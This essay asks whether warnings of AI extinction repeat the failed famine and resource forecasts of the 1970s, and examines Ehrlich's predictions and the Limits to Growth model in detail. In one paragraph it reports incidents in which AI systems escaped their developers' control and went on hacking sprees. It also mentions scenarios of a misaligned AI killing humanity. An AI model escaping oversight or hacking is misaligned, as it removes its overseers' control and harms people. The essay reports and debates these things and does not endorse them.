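# Whether AI extinction warnings repeat the failed doom forecasts of the 1970s

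## The comparison and the arguments inside it

Critics of the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone often reply that experts have wrongly forecast doom before. They most often cite *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines that never came on the scale he described. The comparison is now common in newspapers and politics, and it combines several separate arguments.

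The older warnings were Malthusian, meaning they forecast that a growing population would outrun food or some other resource. The term comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford University, revived the idea when the world had about 3.5 billion people, and told readers that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. Four years later another bestseller, *The Limits to Growth*, added warnings that minerals would run out and pollution would build up. World population has since passed 8 billion, and food output has grown faster still, according to Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*.

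The newer warnings concern superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The fear is that such a system might be misaligned, pursuing something other than what its developers intended, and that nobody would be able to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Others who share the worry give lower odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026).

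### How the comparison spread

Archie McKenzie compared Ehrlich and Yudkowsky in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), published the same week as the *Time* article. The essay opens with a quotation from Ehrlich that a reader in 2023 might have taken for Yudkowsky's: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." It also pairs Ehrlich's statement that most of the people who would die in the greatest cataclysm in history were already alive with Yudkowsky's statement that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. McKenzie calls both men fatalists and closes with a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, about how many years the world must go on not ending before a forecaster concludes that the reasoning was wrong. McKenzie predicts that Yudkowsky will never name a date.

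Part of McKenzie's essay criticised Yudkowsky's arguments without reference to Ehrlich. Yudkowsky had likened humans fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. McKenzie objected that chess is bounded and easy to simulate, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, which the real world does not allow. He also complained that Yudkowsky ignored diminishing returns to intelligence. A reader replied below the essay that machines mastered chess decades ago because it is tidy, and that this is no evidence that they cannot master messier things after more research. The reader also saw no reason for diminishing returns to begin exactly at the level of the human brain, which runs on 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal.

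James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a longer list of earlier panics in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. It includes a 1964 *New Republic* article declaring an age of famine, claims from the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, and "peak oil", the idea that oil production would soon reach its maximum and then decline. Lewis assumed that the extinction warnings are false and asked only why people make them.

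The Indian columnist Swaminathan Aiyar put more weight on why the old forecasts failed. In *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (The Economic Times, October 2025), he attributed their failure to human ingenuity and the ability of markets to adapt, and cited the bet over resource prices that Ehrlich lost to the economist Julian Simon. He added the early fears about genetic engineering to the list of alarms that came to little. He acknowledged that AI brings new problems, including disinformation.

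Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and columnists went back over his record. Suderman (2026), in *The Media's Overpopulation Panic*, proposed him as "History's Wrongest Man". Goldberg (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, called him the most influential Chicken Little of the past century. Michael McKenna, in The Washington Times (2026), asked readers to remember Ehrlich the next time "a carnival barker of doom" heads their way. Neither Goldberg nor McKenna mentioned AI, which the public had by then largely stopped discussing after the alarm of 2023, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In April, Ben Landau-Taylor linked the two topics again in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which traced a line of technological doom stories from the First World War to AI.

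Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, traces the alarm of September 2026 to several incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and went on hacking sprees, and to public statements by current and former Anthropic employees. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He soon repeated the warning to the television journalist Anderson Cooper, and Marcus (2026) responded with annoyance in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. On 11 September, the Issues & Insights editorial board replied with *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), which opens with quotations from Coxon on AI, the activist Greta Thunberg on climate change, and Ehrlich on famine.

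Within days President Donald Trump was calling fears about AI safety a "hoax" and likening them to warnings about global warming, according to a BBC report that Sinclair reproduced in *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* (2026). The political scientist John Mueller compared fears about AI to earlier predictions of world war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker called most of the doom scenarios preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), a blogger who takes them seriously. On 26 October The Irish Times published *AI apocalypse?* (2026), a column whose headline described "the end of the world is nigh" as one of humanity's oldest catch cries.

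Ehrlich's own movement took a different view. In *Editor's Note, September 2026* (2026), the editor of the magazine of Population Connection, which Ehrlich helped to found, complained that journalists had "gloated" over his famine forecast. The quarrel about him has continued. On 3 December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a scientific journal for printing a eulogy that called him a visionary.

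### What kind of claim a warning makes

The three quotations at the head of the Issues & Insights editorial make different kinds of claim. In 1970, Ehrlich predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death within ten years. Thunberg, as the editors quote her, warned that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. Coxon wrote that AI "can" kill everyone by 2030, but a longer quotation from his post further down shows that he was reporting what the people building AI believe.

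The forecasts differ in how many people die. Ehrlich's famine would have killed a large part of humanity but left most of it alive. An extinction warning is a public claim that a technology or trend could kill all humans. Writers on both sides blur this distinction. Lewis, at CSIS, calls nuclear war an "existential" threat and then describes hundreds of millions of deaths and the ruin of entire economies, a catastrophe that would leave survivors. Even a disaster that killed 99 percent of today's 8.3 billion people would leave about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany, who could rebuild, while extinction would leave no one. Some of the older language did suggest extinction, such as Ehrlich's line about "the end."

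The other difference is what the speaker commits to. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. A scenario is a detailed course of events under stated assumptions, and the person offering it need not think it will happen. The table lists the main kinds, with an earlier and a recent example of each.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker asserts | Earlier example | AI example | What would refute it |
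|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | The event will happen by a stated time | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s and 1980s (Ehrlich, 1968) | On the current path, an AI that matches an AI lab's researchers arrives in 2027 (the AI Futures Project, quoted by Wennerberg) | The date passes without the event |
| Probabilistic warning | The event has a stated or implied chance of happening | "Even money" that England will not exist in 2000 (Ehrlich in 1971, quoted by Goldberg) | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade (Hubinger, 2026) | No single outcome, unless the chance was near 0 or 1 |
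| Conditional warning | The event will follow if something else happens first | Nuclear extinction unless nations give up the weapons (*The Fate of the Earth*, 1982, quoted by Mueller) | Everyone dies if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI (Yudkowsky, 2023) | The condition comes true and the event does not follow |
| Scenario | Given these assumptions, events could run like this | The computer runs in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | *AI 2027* (2025), a story in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered germs | Events alone cannot; critics have to attack the assumptions |

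Real warnings mix these. Coxon gives a deadline but says only "could". *AI 2027* is a scenario with a year in its title. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that its authors considered that year the single most likely one when they published, though their median estimates were later. The mixing matters to critics too. Mueller complains that someone who gives a 10 percent chance of doom can claim, if nothing happens, to have been 90 percent right.

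### Four arguments that travel together

McKenzie's essay contains four arguments, and most later versions of the comparison repeat some of them. They should be considered separately because a reader can accept one and reject another.

The best-known argument, the argument from the record, is that people have predicted catastrophe many times and it has not come, so the AI prediction will probably fail too. This argument relies on a reference class, the group of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is. Car insurers use one when they price a policy for a new driver. They have no record for that driver, but they know how often drivers of the same age have crashed, and that frequency is called the base rate. If no forecast of doom in the class has ever come true, the base rate is zero, which is a strong initial reason to doubt the newest forecast.

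The comparison then depends on which past cases are counted, and the critics disagree about that. McKenzie includes religious prophecies of the end of days. Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, leaves them out, arguing that those believers expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas in the modern stories technology destroys civilisation. The critics disagree more sharply about nuclear war. Mueller treats it as a leading example of a false alarm, while Lewis sets nuclear weapons apart as the only technology ever built that could have caused an existential catastrophe.

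Another argument concerns why people believe the warnings. McKenzie holds that evolution has left humans inclined to see doom where there is none. Lewis argues that films about nuclear war led audiences to expect science to run out of control, that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2008 financial crisis weakened confidence that democracies can manage change, and that media companies found that frightening stories draw larger audiences. Landau-Taylor says that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. McKenzie adds that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky have staked too much of their reputations on doom to reconsider it. These arguments explain why people would believe a warning even if it were false, but they are also compatible with its being true.

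The argument from adaptation holds that doom forecasts fail because forecasters extend a trend and leave out how people will respond to it. In McKenzie's summary, world population doubled after 1968 while agricultural efficiency tripled. McKenna credits Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose work began the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through poorer countries. Edgy Optimist argues more cautiously that nobody can rely on innovation, but that any forecast should take account of a pattern that has lasted this long. Applied to AI, the argument is that societies will find defences as the dangers appear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a careful case of this sort, recommending resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover, as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

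The remaining argument is that people do harm when they act on a false alarm. McKenzie links Ehrlich's ideas to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and sees a parallel in the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training powerful AI systems, on the view that delay kills patients whom AI-discovered drugs would have saved. Lewis expects needless regulation to stifle economies and to hurt the poor more than elites. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, thinks existing laws, with some changes, can handle the dangers. According to the Knight paper, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Even if the warning is not certainly false, this argument holds when the harm from acting on it outweighs the protection, which depends on how likely the danger is and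 on what exactly people propose to do.

Defenders of the AI warnings have three main replies. First, they point out that their warnings mostly state probabilities, so a decade without disaster would not refute them as the 1980s refuted Ehrlich. Second, they say the mechanism is different. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues from the steady rise in machine intelligence rather than from shortages. Third, a disaster that people prevent looks like a false alarm afterwards, so the list of failed warnings may include some that worked. Ehrlich's admirers make the same argument for him, but Goldberg rejects it because Ehrlich had written that the mass deaths would come whatever anyone did.

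## The Population Bomb and the famines it predicted

Goldberg relies on the opening passage of *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), which declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Growing more food could save many lives, he wrote, but it would only be a "stay of execution" unless governments also brought population growth under control.

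Ehrlich was a butterfly expert who had started giving public talks about population. The head of the Sierra Club, a conservation group, urged him to write a book. He and his wife Anne, who received no credit, wrote it in "three weeks of evenings", according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026). Readers ignored it at first, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* notes, but it eventually sold 3 million copies. Ehrlich became a regular guest on *The Tonight Show* and repeated his forecast in many places, sometimes with different dates or numbers. Later writers often confuse these versions.

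### Dates, scenarios and odds

According to PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, Ehrlich wrote in *New Scientist* in December 1967 that famines would come sometime between 1970 and 1985. The prologue of *The Population Bomb* narrowed this to the 1970s, and the twelfth printing, from February 1970, still had that date. Later editions have "the 1970s and 1980s". Bauch, in *The Bomb That Never Went Off*, quotes the later wording as the book's first sentence, which if anything helps Ehrlich by giving his forecast ten more years to come true.

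Later in the book, Ehrlich was less certain. He wrote that the scale of the famines was hard to guess, though "there will be famines". If the optimists were right, hunger would stay at its 1968 level for perhaps two decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come possibly in the early 1970s and "certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised readers to plan on that assumption. In the last chapter he considered whether he might be wrong, and called it "highly unlikely".

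Ehrlich also wrote three scenarios for the next fifteen years or so. In one, set in 1972 and 1973, food riots in China and a war in Thailand lead to American nuclear strikes. China responds by setting off five bombs in the sea near the West Coast, and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a decade of famine and plague ends in a general nuclear war in 1980. The northern two-thirds of the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and the survivors in the south slowly die out, leaving cockroaches as the most intelligent creatures. In the third, which Ehrlich called cheerful, the United States cuts off food to India and Egypt, a new pope approves contraception and abortion, and perhaps half a billion people starve before an international recovery plan begins in 1985.

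Ehrlich told readers that his scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions" and that none of them would come true as stated. But in the same sentence he wrote that they "describe the kinds of disasters that will occur" in the coming "famine decades", so he was disclaiming only the details of the scenarios and still predicting famines.

In the cockroach scenario, hunger leads to war and humans go extinct, with nuclear weapons causing most of the deaths. In the prologue, Ehrlich also warns that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion" unless birth and death rates came into balance. The book therefore did discuss extinction, but the famine forecast that made Ehrlich notorious did not predict it.

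Ehrlich's public statements went further than the book. In the 1970 prediction that Issues & Insights quotes, he said that 100 to 200 million people would starve to death each year. Some 42 million people died of all causes in 1968, at a death rate of about 12 per 1,000, so even the lower figure would have more than tripled the number of deaths in the world.

Critics usually repeat Ehrlich's remark about England without its odds. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, attributes it to *The Population Bomb* and presents it as a flat prediction that England "will not exist in the year 2000". In the version Goldberg quotes, Ehrlich gave only even odds that England would be gone by 2000, and England's survival does not refute that. Still, it is hard to see what evidence could have justified odds that high.

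### From doubling times to famine

The argument that famines were coming begins with compound growth. In one of Ehrlich's examples, a population has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so it grows by 2 percent a year. If it starts at 1 million, it adds 20,000 people in the first year and 20,400 in the second, because the 2 percent now applies to the newcomers as well. It reaches almost exactly 2 million after 35 years, whereas doubling would take 50 years if it added a flat 20,000 people a year. As a rule of thumb, the doubling time in years is 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

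By Ehrlich's figures, world population took about 200 years to double to 1 billion, around 1850, and 80 years to double again, around 1930. By 1968 the doubling time was about 37 years. At that rate, the 3.5 billion people of 1968 would have become 7 billion by 2005 and about 10.4 billion by 2026. The actual population today is 8.3 billion. Ehrlich argued that such growth had to stop, either because births fell or because deaths rose. To show this, he projected it 900 years ahead, to about 100 people on every square yard of the planet.

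Ehrlich doubted that birth rates would fall in time. Modern medicine had quickly reduced deaths in poor countries. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate dropped from 22 per 1,000 in 1945 to 10 in 1954, mainly because DDT killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Birth rates in poor countries remained high, and about 40 percent of their people were under 15, so the next generation of parents had already been born. Ehrlich thought family planning programmes only helped couples have as many children as they wanted, and they wanted many. India had run such a programme for 16 years while its growth rate rose from about 1.3 percent to nearly 3 percent.

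Bauch argues that if populations grew because fewer people were dying, that growth was itself a sign that the old limits had moved. In his view, Ehrlich was in effect complaining that lower mortality might lead to higher mortality. But that worry is not contradictory. A vaccine can keep children alive this year without providing the grain they will need in fifteen years, which depends on farming.

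Ehrlich could point to a few alarming years in farming. He wrote that food production in poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958 and had then fallen behind. In 1966, the world's population grew by some 70 million, but after bad harvests food production did not grow, and food per person fell 2 percent. The United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year, and its surpluses were gone. Harvests were good almost everywhere in 1967, but food per person was still below its 1964 level. Ehrlich credited this recovery largely to good weather. He was less willing to blame the bad years on bad weather, although he acknowledged that India's monsoons had failed.

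He then considered and rejected most ways of producing more food. Nearly all unfarmed land was too dry or too poor, and some tropical soils hardened into something like rock when farmers cleared them. Nobody knew how to farm the open sea. Even on the industry's most optimistic forecast, desalting plants would supply a thirtieth of the water the United States alone would need in 1984.

Ehrlich made an exception for high-yield grains, which he thought had the "highest potential" of any current programme for reducing the famines. Rice yields in poor countries were 1,000 to 1,500 pounds an acre, and the new grains might raise them towards the 4,000 to 6,000 pounds that farmers got in the United States and Japan. Farmers had planted an estimated 16 million acres with the new varieties in the 1967–68 season, and Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, thought the area might double in a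 year. Ehrlich hoped Brown was right but considered it wiser to plan for the worse outcome, because nobody had grown these plants on a large scale for long and pests or a new disease might destroy them.

Raymond Ewell, an expert whom Ehrlich quoted at length, said that India could feed 200 million more people by 2000, and maybe by 1990, but not by 1980. Bauch and others now attribute Ewell's forecast to Ehrlich, who clearly agreed with it. Ehrlich added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to be self-sufficient by 1971, "if ever".

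### The countries that could not be saved

Before Ehrlich's book appeared, the brothers William and Paul Paddock, a plant pathologist and a retired diplomat, had predicted when the crisis would come in *Famine 1975!*, published in 1967. They expected that from 1975 the United States would be unable to feed the hungry countries while also meeting its own domestic and commercial needs, and that Canada, Australia and Argentina would contribute little, according to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* from October 1968. The Paddocks knew about Borlaug's wheat but, according to The PorPor Books Blog, thought it would not be enough to save countries such as India, Egypt and Haiti.

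The Paddocks proposed to ration American food aid by triage. Army doctors with too many casualties first treat the wounded who will live only if they get help. They leave aside those who will die anyway and those who can wait. The Paddocks put India, Egypt and Haiti among the hopeless cases, and Libya and the Gambia among the countries that could manage alone. They would have sent the food to countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia, where it might prevent famine.

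Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt some version of this plan, and said that *Famine 1975!* might be remembered as one of the most important books of the age. He suggested applying the plan to regions as well as countries, so that West Pakistan might receive aid and East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, might not. He would have made population control a condition of the aid, and he was prepared to accept coercion.

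By the mid-1970s, people were publicly debating triage. Time's *Special Section* on the food crisis reported that death rates were rising in ten countries south of the Sahara, in parts of Central America and in some rural areas of India. According to Religion Online's *The Ethics of Triage*, a report for a US House subcommittee raised the question of whether Americans would some day have to take part in "Food Triage". *The Ethics of Triage* objected that food was plentiful and that the problem was sharing it. In *Fear of Trying*, a response to triage, Berg (1975) of the World Bank wrote that warnings about food and population had been around for at least a decade but had only recently received attention. A reader in 1974 could reasonably have thought that Ehrlich's famines were beginning.

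A Dr Barraclough, quoted in The Press' *‘Leave poorest to starve’ argued* (1975), called the idea of abandoning nations to famine "unsavoury rubbish". He pointed out that France had about as much arable land per person as India and still produced large surpluses. The comparison showed how much more food India might grow on the land it already had. Ehrlich's own figures for rice showed the same gap between harvests in poor countries and those farmers elsewhere already achieved.

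### What happened instead

World population kept growing, but the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. The food supply per person has grown by more than a third since the 1960s. Reason also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024. The 8.2 percent figure is the United Nations estimate for the whole world, so the improvement in developing countries was somewhat smaller. More than 600 million people still did not have enough to eat in 2024.

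The United Nations keeps no official count of deaths from hunger, according to the online encyclopedia entry *The Population Bomb*, which has left some room for argument about whether Ehrlich was wrong. But his forecast can be checked against the overall death rate. "Hundreds of millions" of deaths means at least 200 million, or 20 million extra deaths a year over a decade. In a world of about 4 billion people, that would have raised the death rate by 5 per 1,000, from about 12 to about 17. Instead, by the encyclopedia's figures, the rate fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90. Some of that decline reflects the youth of fast-growing populations, but deaths on the scale Ehrlich forecast would still have shown up in the rate.

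Several smaller famines did occur in the 1970s. The worst, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, together killed at most a few million people by the usual estimates. Time put the deaths in Ethiopia at about 100,000 during the famine, but warned that nobody knew the true number. Drought had ruined the crops there, and then record rains washed away roads and overturned supply trucks.

The famine in Bangladesh in the autumn of 1974 had little to do with the total amount of food. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that the country had more food per person that year than in the years around it. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice shot up, so they could not afford to eat. The University of Texas at Austin's *Food Bungle in Bangladesh* describes how Washington also used food aid for political leverage and increased it substantially in 1975, partly because the government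 had changed to one-party rule. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge forced city people into the fields and took away much of the harvest. Rapid population growth may have made these countries more vulnerable, but it does not explain why the famines came when they did.

India, the Paddocks' most important hopeless case, had no famine of the kind they expected. Ehrlich had quoted another expert, Louis Bean, who gave two-to-one odds that the grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. The 1970–71 harvest was about 108 million tonnes. According to Bauch, India became self-sufficient in food in the 1970s, and its population grew by roughly 160 million by 1980. Self-sufficiency meant the country could meet demand without relying on imports, but many Indians were still too poor to buy enough food.

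How badly Ehrlich did depends partly on which statements one counts. The table sorts the main ones by how firmly he made them.

| Statement | How firmly he put it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s (1968) | Firm, with a date, whatever anyone does | Did not happen |
| The world death rate rises substantially (1968) | Firm: "nothing can prevent" it | It fell |
| Large famines come within the next decade or so (1968) | Firm that they would come, unsure how large | Several famines, far smaller than he feared |
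| Massive famines by the early 1980s at the latest (1968) | Only if the pessimists are right, as he thought they were | Did not happen |
| The United States is "dying of thirst" in 1984 (1968) | Only if growth, water use and damage to watersheds continue | Did not happen |
| The three scenarios (1968) | Possibilities, none expected to come true as written | None did |
| 100 to 200 million people starve each year (1970) | Firm, within ten years | Did not happen |
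| England no longer exists in 2000 (1971) | Even money | England still exists |

Ehrlich did hedge his predictions, and critics often leave the hedges out. But he put his firmest statements on the first page and in the press, where most people would have seen them.

### Why the food kept ahead

High-yield grains did the most to avert the famines predicted for the 1970s. Their success was already visible when the book came out. West Pakistan expected its spring 1968 wheat harvest to beat the previous record by about 10 percent, a figure Ehrlich included in a quotation from Brown. Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970.

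The new plants needed fertiliser to give their best yields. Chemists had known how to make nitrogen fertiliser from air since 1909, and Bauch cites an estimate that the process has made it possible to feed another four to five billion people. Ehrlich knew the new varieties responded well to fertiliser, but he was more worried about what the extra chemicals would do to the soil and water.

Trade and relief were older still. Steamships and railways had carried grain from countries with a surplus to countries with a shortage since the nineteenth century. Ehrlich gave trade little weight because, by his count, only ten countries had grown more food than they consumed in 1966. He even called most rich countries overpopulated on the ground that they could not feed themselves, and warned that once there was no food for sale they would "find the money rather indigestible". Food has remained for sale,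 and Egypt, which the Paddocks had given up on, still buys a large part of its wheat abroad. Relief shipments of American grain had helped India in 1966, and an international effort in the 1970s saved more than a million Africans from starvation, according to Time.

The fall in birth rates was harder to see in 1968, though there were signs. Bauch notes that world population growth peaked in the mid-1960s and has slowed ever since. Japan had halved its birth rate after the war, and growth was slowing in Taiwan and South Korea. Ehrlich discussed all three and dismissed them as special cases. He compared people who took comfort from falling birth rates to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in late December and announces that spring is coming.

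The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that births per mother later fell from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008. The first figure fits developing countries; the world average in 1972 was nearer 4.5. Ehrlich told the newspaper that the causes were women's education, new jobs for women, better access to contraception and the rising cost of a large family. Bauch adds the move to cities. More than half of countries are now below 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run, and the United Nations expects world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080, as Reason reports.

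The 1970s passed without mass starvation because food production rose, not because birth rates fell. Fewer births meant fewer people to feed, but nearly all the people whom Ehrlich expected to starve were already alive, and the world still added close to a billion people between 1968 and 1980. Lower fertility made the difference later, when it meant that food production would not have to keep up with population growth indefinitely.

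In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug said that the Green Revolution had won only "a breathing space", which could last three decades if countries carried it through, and that the "frightening power of human reproduction" also had to be curbed. According to Kovarik, he made a point of agreeing with Ehrlich. They agreed about the long-term problem, but Borlaug's forecast was very different for the next ten years, the period on which Ehrlich had staked his reputation.

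### Ehrlich's defence

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the original book's basic message was even more important than forty years earlier, but admitted that its scenarios had been far off, especially in timing. According to PaperBackSwap, Ehrlich also conceded that he had underestimated the Green Revolution and suggested that his book had helped lower birth rates. The contents list at MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, shows that the journal published the paper alongside an editorial titled "The Persistence of Population Pessimism".

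Much of the defence moved from famine to the environment. Kovarik reports that in 2009 Ehrlich, with climate change and toxic pollution in mind, called *The Population Bomb* "way too optimistic". The theory behind this was a formula that he and the physicist John Holdren had published in 1971, I = P × A × T, in which human impact on the environment equals population times affluence (consumption per person) times a factor for technology. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) objects that consumption per person is just total consumption divided by population, so population cancels out of the formula, leaving total consumption times technology. Dorling concludes that impact has nothing to do with the number of people. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because total consumption itself depends on how many people are consuming. Ehrlich may well have been right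 that more people do more damage at a given standard of living, but that would not make a forecast about starvation in the 1970s correct.

In *Department of They Just Don’t Get It*, the economist Peter Klein (2009) called Ehrlich unrepentant and said that none of the book's predictions of dwindling resources, exponential population growth and falling living standards had come true. Klein was right about living standards but too sweeping about population, which had nearly doubled by then.

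According to the encyclopedia entry *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich defended the book in 2009 by suggesting that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That is about 5 to 7 million a year over 41 years. In the book, he had put hunger deaths for 1968 at a minimum of 3.5 million, and had also cited an estimate of 5 million a year for Indian children alone. His later total is therefore roughly what one would expect if the hunger of 1968 had continued while the population grew. In 1968 he had described almost exactly that outcome as what would happen if the optimists were right.

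## The Limits to Growth and how its scenarios were remembered

Ehrlich dated his famines in the first lines of his book. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), the other bestselling warning of the period, was more careful. It warned that if population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use kept growing as they were, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. It also said that people could avoid this by stabilising population and industry, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances.

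The Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, officials and businesspeople, sponsored the study, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it. Dennis Meadows directed a team of 17 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his wife Donella Meadows was the lead author. They built on the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had sketched a model of the world on the flight home from a Club meeting in 1970. Forrester published his version in *World Dynamics* (1971), and the Meadows team developed its own, called World3.

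### How World3 works

World3 tracks five main stocks, or quantities that build up or run down over time: population, capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. At each step, the computer adds what flows into a stock and subtracts what flows out. Next year's population, for example, is this year's plus births minus deaths. Brian Hayes, who rebuilt the program line by line for American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), counted about 150 equations. Of these, 12 calculate stocks, 21 calculate flows, and the rest connect the stocks and flows. The model also needs more than 400 constants and starting values.

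The connections form feedback loops. Two of them drive growth, because more people have more children and more factories produce more goods, including new factories. Other loops hold growth back. As the population grows, there is less food per person and more people die. As mines run down, it takes more capital to extract the same amount of metal. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. The model is very coarse, with a single resource standing for everything from oil to iron, a single pollutant, and no countries.

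The "standard run" starts in 1900 and assumes no major change in how the world works. It roughly follows the real figures up to 1970, when about 95 percent of the original resources remain, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. After that, industry grows so large that it uses them up quickly. Extraction takes more capital, which leaves less to invest in new factories. Eventually factories wear out faster than they are replaced, and industrial output falls. Farms and hospitals depend on industry for fertiliser, energy and equipment, so food and health care decline too. Population rises for a while, then falls as the death rate climbs. In Hayes's account, the resources are gone by the middle of the twenty-first century.

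Delays cause population and industry to overshoot their limits instead of levelling off. Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children. Some pollutants take 20 years to make people ill. Society has time to notice such effects and respond if growth is slow, but fast growth takes it well past the limit before the damage appears.

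Meadows and colleagues then changed the assumptions to see whether the collapse would go away.

| Change to the standard run | What happens |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources | Pollution stops growth |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution stops growth |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Farmland runs out and food shortages stop growth |
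| The same, with doubled crop yields as well | Pollution stops growth again |
| Perfect voluntary birth control instead of doubled yields | Food shortages stop growth 10 to 20 years later |
| All of these measures together | Food, resource and pollution crises arrive together before 2100 |
| Population constant from 1975 and capital from 1985, with no new technology | Stability for a time, then resource shortages |
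| Population constant from 1975 and capital from 1990, with new technology and more spending on services | No collapse; average income is three times the 1970 world level |
| A gentler version of that plan, begun in 1975 | No collapse, at a lower standard of living |
| The gentler version, begun in 2000 | Food and resource shortages before 2100 |

In every run that did not restrain growth, removing one limit let population and industry grow until they hit another. The team concluded that technology could postpone the collapse but not prevent it.

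### The table of mineral reserves

Much of the book's later reputation comes from a table that has little to do with World3. For each of 19 minerals and fuels, the table gives three estimates of how many years reserves would last. The first assumes that people keep using known reserves at the current rate. The second assumes that use keeps growing at its recent pace. The third also assumes growing use, but with five times the known reserves.

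The book's worked example is chromium. Known reserves were about 775 million tonnes and mines produced 1.85 million tonnes a year, so at constant use the reserves would last about 420 years. But use was growing by 2.6 percent a year. If use starts at C tonnes a year and grows at a rate r, total use over T years is C(e^(rT) − 1)/r. Chromium runs out when this total equals the reserves. Writing s for the 420 years that they would last at constant use, this gives

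T = ln(rs + 1) / r

With r = 0.026 and s = 420, rs + 1 is 11.92. Its natural logarithm is about 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives 95 years. Five times the reserves would last 154 years, only 59 years longer, because people would by then be using much more each year.

Meadows and colleagues considered even this too simple. They ran a separate model in which chromium became more expensive as the ores got poorer, so buyers used less of it and switched to other metals. In this model, mining almost stopped after 125 years, with about 5 percent of the chromium still in the ground but too costly to extract. Doubling the reserves extended the period to 145 years.

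The table gives other materials much shorter lifetimes than chromium under growing use: 9 years for gold, 13 for silver and mercury, 15 for tin, 18 for zinc, 20 for petroleum and 21 for copper. Counting from 1972, gold would run out in 1981 and petroleum in 1992. Turner (2014) complains that critics came to read the table this way and said the book had predicted that these resources would run out by about 1990.

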